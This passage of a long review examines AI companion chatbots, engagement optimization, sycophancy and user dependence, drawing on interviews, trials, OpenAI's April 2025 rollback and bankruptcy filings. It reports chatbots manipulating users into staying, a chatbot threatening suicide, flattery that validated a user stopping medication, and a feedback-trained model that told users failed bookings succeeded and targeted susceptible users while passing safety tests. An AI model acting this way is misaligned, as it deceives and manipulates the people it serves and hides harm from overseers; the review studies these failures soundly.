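People therefore stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more, which looks like the gap between wanting and liking. But the resemblance is loose, because sensitization builds up over many exposures and this was a single message. A person can also be glad to have satisfied their curiosity. Participants also said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so they may not have cared much about leaving. A British trial of friendly chatbots, covered later, tested for the same gap over a longer period.

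Clingy and aggressive replies made people much more inclined to quit (last column of the table), so a company that cares about retention has a reason to remove them. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and didn't measurably make them more inclined to quit, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. If people act on these stated intentions, competition will tend to eliminate the clingy and aggressive replies and leave the most effective tactic in place.

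### People who struggled to leave

A delay of a minute or two isn't compulsive use. Most of the evidence about people who tried and failed to give up a companion comes from their own accounts.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports interviews with 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI when they were about 18 to 25. One man wanted to leave the app Kindroid but kept returning because its animated characters waved and moved their mouths when they spoke. One woman was about to delete Replika after her exams when its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another woman was frightened when she tried to break up with a Character.AI chatbot that had become possessive and insulting, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. A user had based that character on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from an attempt to keep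 her as a user.

A third woman said that her AI boyfriend would pick a fight and block her, and that winning him back used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, list such conflict among seven ways chatbots exploit people's instinct to look after relationships. Others include asking the user for care, discouraging human friendships, and ending each reply with a question or an offer. They found the last pattern in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as in companion apps. Most of what they say about how these patterns raise revenue is plausible guesswork about what a company could do, but they want to ban engagement optimization altogether.

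These interviews can show that something happens but not how often. The researchers recruited participants through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, partly by contacting people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share. Ten of the 16 were still in their relationships, and some were plainly content. One autistic man, whose companion was also autistic, thought it was well worth the $40 he paid.

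*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* draws on more people but knows less about each. Its researchers searched Reddit for posts and comments by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots, and analysed 334 of them. They could assign 224 to one of three types:

- **Escapist roleplay (125 cases).** The person is absorbed in fictional worlds and characters, often several at once, and comes to prefer them to daily life.
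- **Pseudosocial companion (86 cases).** The person is attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist, often because they are lonely.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole (13 cases).** The person can't stop asking questions, and may think of it as being productive.

Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation with chatbots, 32% described conflict with other parts of life such as schoolwork, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again. Two dreamed about relapsing. If these accounts are honest, they describe link 3, and some also describe link 4. But people seeking help with an addiction are the most likely to post about it, so the figures don't apply to chatbot users in general. The researchers also cite critics who see too little evidence of real impairment to call it an addiction.

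More than half of the classified cases were roleplay, in which the attraction was a story that could go anywhere and never had to end. Banning guilt trips at the end of a conversation would do little for these people. What helped also differed by type of use. Writing, drawing, gaming and other hobbies helped in 18 of the 19 entries where people rated them, mostly in roleplay cases. Spending time with other people helped all four companion users who reported trying it and none of the three roleplayers. Simply trying to stop worked about half the time. These numbers are small, so they can only suggest what to test.

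One retention tactic in the Reddit posts was certainly deliberate. When users tried to delete a Character.AI account, a pop-up warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". This warning was part of the app's own menu, not a line that a language model improvised in the middle of a story.

Knox and colleagues observe that relationships with AI companions also have no natural end. A human friend may move away or get busy, but the chatbot is available for as long as the company runs it, and some Replika users feel guilty about abandoning theirs. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could learn from the Tamagotchi, a popular 1990s digital pet. Children were upset when their pets died of neglect, but in some versions a well-kept pet grew up, found a partner and left.

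### Relief from loneliness

Companion apps help some people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness because people felt heard. In part of that research, 314 people talked to a GPT-4-based chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. The same team has evidence that companions both comfort people and make it harder for them to leave, and the two findings are compatible.

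Conversations in that study had a fixed 15-minute limit, so the benefit didn't depend on keeping people talking for as long as possible. That benefit may not carry over to an app that tries to make every session longer, or to someone who has used one for two years.

Evidence on whether AI companions affect people's other relationships is mixed. Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial of Replika found no significant effect. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites a randomized experiment from 2026 in which a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships, but only for some groups of people.

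In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that the business model pushes companies towards the harmful kind of use. A person who finds friends may no longer need a companion app, so the company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve. They call this the engagement-wellbeing paradox. They accept that the interests of companies and users overlap up to a point, since people pay for what they value. Their argument is theoretical, and Chai's results only partly support it, because the replies that were best at keeping users talking were not the best at bringing them back.

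### An engaged audience that didn't pay

The argument also assumes that engagement is profitable. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, had a great deal of it and went bankrupt.

Character.ai's users create characters and talk to those made by others. In about four years, the platform became popular enough that investors at one point valued the company at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism. Several families sued, claiming that their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

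Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company claimed a "large and engaged user base" but admitted that it could not generate enough cash to continue in its present form. It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

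Engagement may not pay, partly because chatbot replies are expensive. A social media company can show someone another post for almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute every reply from scratch. If a user pays $10 a month and each reply costs half a cent, the company starts losing money on that user after 2,000 messages in a month, or about 67 a day. Under a flat subscription, the most compulsive users can therefore be the least profitable.

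This changes if the company sells advertising or charges for extra messages, because each additional message can bring in more than it costs. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed adverts when De Freitas and colleagues examined them, and the woman who kept paying to make up with her AI boyfriend used an app with a message limit. The incentive to prolong conversations will grow if replies become cheaper to produce.

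Character.AI's failure doesn't show that the market will correct the problem. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" together, so we can't tell whether its costs would have made it fail even without the lawsuits. If the lawsuits were decisive, harming users was expensive, but only years after the app launched and after families had reported deaths.

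## ChatGPT in April 2025: what training on user approval produced

Chai rewarded its chatbots for keeping people talking. A company can instead train a chatbot on whether users like its answers. Users can then press thumbs-down when they feel misled or pestered, but a 2024 simulation showed that this kind of training can still produce flattery and much more harmful behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI added such ratings to ChatGPT's training rewards and had to withdraw the update within days.

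### A simulated chatbot learns whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations and began again. They used four settings:

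- **Therapy.** A user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and wants encouragement to give in.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a flight or other ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides.
- **Politics.** A user asks a question that gives away their opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with even extreme political views. The simulated users rated such replies highly, although nobody had asked for them.

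In those runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Most real people who confess a temptation to a therapist probably don't want to be encouraged to give in, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users susceptible to such encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice. It identified the susceptible users from clues in their background, even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

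An example with invented numbers shows why this increases user approval. Suppose susceptible users give a thumbs-up to encouragement 90% of the time and to sound advice 30% of the time, while everyone else gives one to encouragement 10% of the time and to sound advice 80% of the time.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up from other users (98%) | Thumbs-up from susceptible users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
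| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting raises average approval by s(h − c), where s is the share of susceptible users, and h and c are how often they approve of harmful and careful replies. The gain shrinks as s gets smaller, but it stays positive as long as these users prefer the harmful reply. The chatbot also has to identify them. If it identifies all of them in this example, targeting raises average approval as long as it mistakes fewer than about 1.7% of other users for susceptible ones. A company watching only the average would see approval rise by a percentage point.

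It is harder for a chatbot to tailor its answers to please paid raters, because it usually has no information about them, whereas users who rate their own conversations have already revealed things about themselves in the chat.

Williams and colleagues were surprised by how badly their fixes worked. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, though they improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

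Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored about the same as before the training.

The researchers simulated the users and told them what to reward, so the study shows what training can produce if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues themselves call their advice setting unrealistic. They got similar results with larger models from another developer, so the effect isn't limited to one model. They also cite a study with real raters in which training taught models to pass off wrong answers as right. In the study of Claude conversations covered later, real users also gave higher ratings to chats that disempowered them.

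*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar problem that Meta later faced when training chatbot characters for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its engineers considered training directly on predicted thumbs-ups but decided the signal was too easy to exploit. People often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the signal favoured flattery. Chai's labels had the opposite bias, because they penalized goodbyes.

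### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI published two accounts of the April update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, came out within days and blamed short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives most of the detail.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One was the new reward signal from users' ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

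OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave each signal, but the weighting can change which reply scores higher. Suppose honest criticism of a business plan scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted user ratings, while flattery scores 6 and 9. If ratings count a quarter as much as the main signal, honest criticism scores higher overall, 9.25 to 8.25. If they count equally, flattery scores higher, 15 to 13, even though it scores lower on the main signal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general result, that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. Researchers still disagree about how much human ratings are to blame, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests.

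Before release, OpenAI ran the new model through fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although avoiding sycophancy is one of its published rules for its models. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

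OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It admitted that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

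OpenAI would probably have caught the sycophancy if it had required the model to pass a sycophancy test before release. In one simple version, evaluators ask a model to judge the same argument twice, presented once as the user's own and once as an opponent's, and count how often the verdict changes. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured user approval, which the new training had just pushed up. The expert testers noticed the problem, but nothing required OpenAI to delay the release until it had an explanation.

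A general test would have been enough to catch ChatGPT's flattery because it was so widespread that users noticed it within a weekend. The same test might have missed a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which behaved well with 98% of people.

### What employees and users reported

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It reports that by April 2025 the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Several candidates for the update reached the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's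 tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

In its own account, OpenAI mentions that A/B tests track "usage patterns" but doesn't say that return visits favoured the update. The difference matters for link 1 of the chain, because choosing the version that brings the most people back is engagement optimization, even if nobody trained the model to do that.

The AI researcher Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the update was a training and testing error, not a plot to hook users. People who shape model behaviour at several companies had told him that retention wasn't "remotely on their radar". That can be true of the people who train the models even if product managers use retention to choose between finished versions. The A/B result also doesn't prove that flattery brought people back, since HH included other changes that users may have liked.

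Users posted alarming examples of the update's replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version of ChatGPT from late March that was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

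Some of these conversations began before the April update, so that faulty release, which lasted a few days, can't explain them all. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is a large number of vulnerable people for one product to reach, but people also develop both conditions without chatbots, and the estimate doesn't show what caused them.

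OpenAI had some reason to doubt that people who used ChatGPT more were happier. With researchers at MIT, it had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or troubled people use it more, but a company that measures success by return visits would still count them among its best results.

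### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

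Chai's experiments suggested that return visits are a better sign of usefulness than long sessions, but people also return to things they wish they could give up.

Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that goal by attracting new users or getting existing ones to come back more often.

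### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

That safer model was GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. After protests, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure probably understates its appeal, since most people used ChatGPT for free and couldn't choose it. #keep4o (2026), a campaign by its users, called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Other users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

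These people weren't trying to stop, so this looks like a strong preference rather than compulsive use, unless the model had changed what they wanted, which nobody measured. They protested, and OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to offer more control over warmth. So users can get a company to move a chatbot back towards what they enjoy even after it has fixed the training signal.

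### Release tests and sycophancy since then

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. For GPT-5, it also trained against sycophancy by scoring each reply for it and using the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model's sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052 on a fixed set of test messages. In early live tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that reinforcement learning can reduce flattery as well as produce it.

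OpenAI's release tests now include long simulated conversations. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, describes simulated users who press the model on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules on self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%. OpenAI released the update anyway, noting that harmful replies hadn't increased in live experiments. It had also trusted live results over a warning sign in April 2025, although this time the live experiments measured harmful replies and not just user approval. The report has no section on sycophancy.

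Independent tests still find plenty of sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight current models over five messages each. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated data. The models gave in or flattered the user in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 27%. The researchers chose scenarios that were hard to pass, so these aren't rates for everyday use. In 94% of the failures, the problem appeared only after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed it.

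Telling the models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures to 3%, but it also made the models colder. In separate scenarios, GPT-6 Astra ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared 15% of the time, up from 1%. Instructions that asked for both honesty and warmth reduced its sycophancy to 8% without this side effect. The researchers wrote those instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so they may work less well elsewhere. Results may also depend on how people access a model, since *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found differences between access modes of the same models.

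It is less clear whether sycophancy leads people to make worse decisions, or whether they want more of it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on a series of choices, such as investments and donations. Some then discussed the choice with a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their side than against it. Even so, chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people with opposite leanings who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would move them further apart. The chatbot's useful information apparently outweighed its bias.

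When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. These results are reassuring about ordinary decisions and suggest that competition won't push flattery up without limit. But the experiment used short chats about an investment, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries described people who came back every day for many hours. It also didn't test whether a flattering chatbot changes what people want over months of use.

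## The British trial of friendly chatbots: wanting more while liking less

A single conversation can show whether people like a chatbot, but not whether it changes what they want. Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks in spring 2025 to find out whether people would come to want a chatbot more without liking it more, as can happen with drugs in addiction. Their trial is the most direct test so far of link 3, that some people come to use a system against their own judgement.

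The participants were a representative sample of adults rather than a group of people who already had an AI friend. Even so, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and 4% did so daily.

### Friendliness as a dose

Kirk and colleagues call a chatbot relationship-seeking if it jokes, expresses feelings, confides in the user, claims to have had its own experiences and acts as if it cares about the relationship. They produced this behaviour with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations. If they had simply instructed the chatbot to be friendly, a participant could have undone the behaviour by asking it to be more businesslike.

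A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected pairs of replies to the same messages, one relationship-seeking and one distant. They then trained a vector, v, so that adding it to the activations made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely. During the trial, the software changed the activations h at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, to

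h + λv

The trial used five doses, denoted λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model) and 0.5 to 1 (very warm). When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its style, the friendliness of models that relied on instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while that of steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point.

Higher doses of the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Some of the effects below may therefore come from flattery rather than warmth.

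The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a topic (their own emotional and personal concerns, or British policy debates) and a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday and earned £12 an hour. In a separate study, another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again roughly a month later, which helped distinguish the effects of repeated use from the effects of a first session.

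### What changed over the month

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, so "liking less" means a fall of about 3 points over the month. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the relationship-avoiding chatbots, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session.

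This is still a problem for developers who train on people's first reactions, because those reactions overstate how much users will enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later.

The trial also measured how attached people became. The table shows the average difference between the two warm doses and the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
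| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Relied on the chatbot, or wished to between sessions | +2.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

People's sadness about stopping at the end of the week, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the chatbots and slightly faster with the warm ones. Over the same weeks, their excitement faded and they felt less understood, whereas in a human friendship understanding may deepen as the excitement fades.

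The topic mattered as much as the chatbot's manner. People who discussed their own concerns became 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who discussed policy. Memory made little difference, perhaps because a friendly chatbot makes people feel remembered anyway. Even without memory, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalized.

People also became about 5 points more likely to believe that AI is conscious after a month with a warm chatbot, but not after a single session. Such beliefs may influence how a chatbot affects the rest of someone's life. In the three-week Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. They didn't randomly assign those beliefs, so some of the pattern may be due to people who already wanted more connection.

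### The most appealing dose was moderate

Ratings, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of around 0.5. At a dose of 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may cause similar discomfort.

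To see how commercial products compared, they gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, more than halfway from the ordinary Llama model to the peak.

Each unit of dose raised the score by about 2.4 points, so moving from a dose of 0.28 to 0.5 would raise it by about half a point. At the measured pace, the median model would have reached the peak in roughly six months. A company that tests versions on its users has a reason to stop near there, because going further would put people off. Optimization would then have found the most engaging dose, as in link 2 of the chain, even if nobody at the company had thought about attachment.

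Another model graded just one reply to each prompt, so the trend is a rough guide to how these products behave in long conversations. It also doesn't mean models are becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend across 102 models, though warmth and flattery rose together when Kirk and colleagues increased the dose.

### No measurable benefit to health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm chatbots did no better than cold ones on either. The differences were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, and the trial was large enough that a benefit much above 0.1 on either score is unlikely.

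People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed personal concerns ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

That last result could mean the personal conversations did harm, or that the policy debates did some good. People who debated policy for a month ended up in slightly better emotional health than people who had only one session, while those who talked about themselves for a month ended up about the same as the one-session group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. But they didn't randomly assign people to the one-session study or the month-long one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

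### The 23% who wanted more and liked less

Averages can hide people who respond differently, so the researchers drew a trend line for each participant's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and another for their wanting (how sad they were when the week's conversations ended). They then sorted people by whether each line went up or down.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
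| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

For most people, the two moved together. Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0% in the top right as showing signs of dependency formation. To measure how much a warm chatbot added to this group, they used a statistic from medicine, the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

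It is the number of people who must be exposed for one more person to be affected. For warm chatbots compared with cold ones, the number was 23, or about 4 extra people per 100. For people who discussed personal concerns with a warm chatbot, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one, it was 11, or about 9 extra per 100. The second comparison is closer to the difference between having an AI companion and using a plain assistant.

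Based on the published odds ratios, the pattern appeared in roughly 25% of people with warm chatbots and 21% of people with cold ones. In the second comparison, the figures were about 27% and 18%. So most people who showed the pattern would probably have done so even if their chatbot had been cold and talked only about policy.

The category is also easy to fall into, because it depends only on the direction of each line. Someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone with a serious attachment. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two were unrelated, 28% of people would show both by chance. The actual figure was 23%, which suggests that wanting and liking tended to rise and fall together. The differences between the randomized groups are therefore better evidence than the 23%.

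Even for those differences, the evidence varies in strength. The researchers used one-sided tests, which check only for an increase and so halve the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no effect. For warm chatbots alone, the p-value was 0.025, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual cut-off. The evidence is much stronger for warm chatbots combined with personal topics, where the p-value was 0.002.

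### How close this comes to compulsive use

Being sad that something is over is at most a mild form of wanting. People can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to book another. Most of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may not have built steadily, as a growing craving would.

The researchers also tested behaviour at the end by telling people that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. The odds were twice those after a single session, when the implied rate was about 28%. But warm chatbots didn't receive significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness, which also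 kept people talking to companion apps after saying they were leaving.

People became attached even to the cold chatbots, which suggests that repeated contact matters as well as personality. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a plain chatbot once a week. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companion. The study had no comparison group, and its participants may have been unusually ready to form such attachments.

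People's intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence of wanting than their sadness is. That intention was stronger after a month with a warm chatbot, even after accounting for people's earlier intentions, while a single session had no lasting effect. But people still liked the warm chatbots slightly more than the cold ones at the end of the month, so they may have wanted more of something they enjoyed.

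The trial couldn't have revealed compulsive use, because the researchers set how much people used the chatbot and paid them for it. Most participants (93%) said they enjoyed the study. Nobody tried to cut down and failed, and the researchers didn't diagnose anyone with dependence. The trial does show that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment and the desire for AI company without improving people's health. That makes link 3 more plausible, particularly for people who discuss their personal lives with a warm chatbot.

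### A second month-long trial, with ChatGPT

OpenAI's study with MIT was also a randomized trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

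In their first draft, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The revised paper reports no significant effects of either voice or topic on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. People chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who used it more tended to do worse on these measures. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how using ChatGPT affected people.

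Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. So this study, like the British trial, provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

The same participants did change in one way that matches the British results. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared, before and after the month, whom people said they would rather talk to about personal issues. In the group assigned personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much in the group assigned impersonal topics. So in two trials, talking to a chatbot about personal matters made people more inclined to do it again, though both trials relied on what people said rather than what they later did.

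Shi and colleagues argue that many people come to rely on AI for support without meaning to, for example by asking for help with a tense email to a colleague and ending up venting about them. If so, rules that cover only companion apps would miss much of this use.

Smaller experiments don't always find that people want chatbots more over time. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* found that 52 people felt no more dependent on chatbots after friendly AI chats than after writing in a journal.

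### Whether chatbots help depends on the alternative

The largest trial had worse results. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate dinner alone more often.

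*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial's 12,365 participants found the conversations pleasant but spent less time in person with friends and family. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking with AI may sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person less inclined to go out or call somebody. That would fit the British finding that conversations about personal topics were slightly worse for emotional health than policy debates.

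A sample this large can detect very small effects, so the results needn't mean that anyone became seriously unwell. Participants also had these conversations because researchers asked them to, which makes the result good evidence that chatbots can displace time with other people. But it also means that the harm arose without any compulsion to use the chatbot. The result is therefore closer to link 4 than to link 3, and it fits link 4 only partly, because a lonelier person hasn't necessarily lost the ability to run their own life.

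Other studies have found benefits. An earlier paper by De Freitas and colleagues, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), included a week-long experiment with about 1,100 people. Those who talked to a companion daily reported an average drop in loneliness of 16 points out of 100, De Freitas wrote in the Greek newspaper To Vima. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes this relief as temporary, but cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved students' wellbeing compared with students who didn't get it.

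PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study that also found a benefit. Isolated people may have the most to gain, since someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone gives up less by talking to a chatbot than someone who would have had dinner with a friend. Osmonbekov describes a New York pilot programme with nearly 1,000 older participants that reported a decline in loneliness.

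In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned first-year students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Of the 296 students, only those who texted a person became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam reduced negative mood more than journaling did, but had no more effect on loneliness than journaling.

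The comparison may have favoured the humans, since the student pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. Li thinks feeling less lonely may depend on the chance to give support as well as receive it.

After the two weeks, the students who had texted a human stranger were the most likely to keep going, ahead of those who had texted Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend.

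## Loss of agency in 1.5 million Claude conversations

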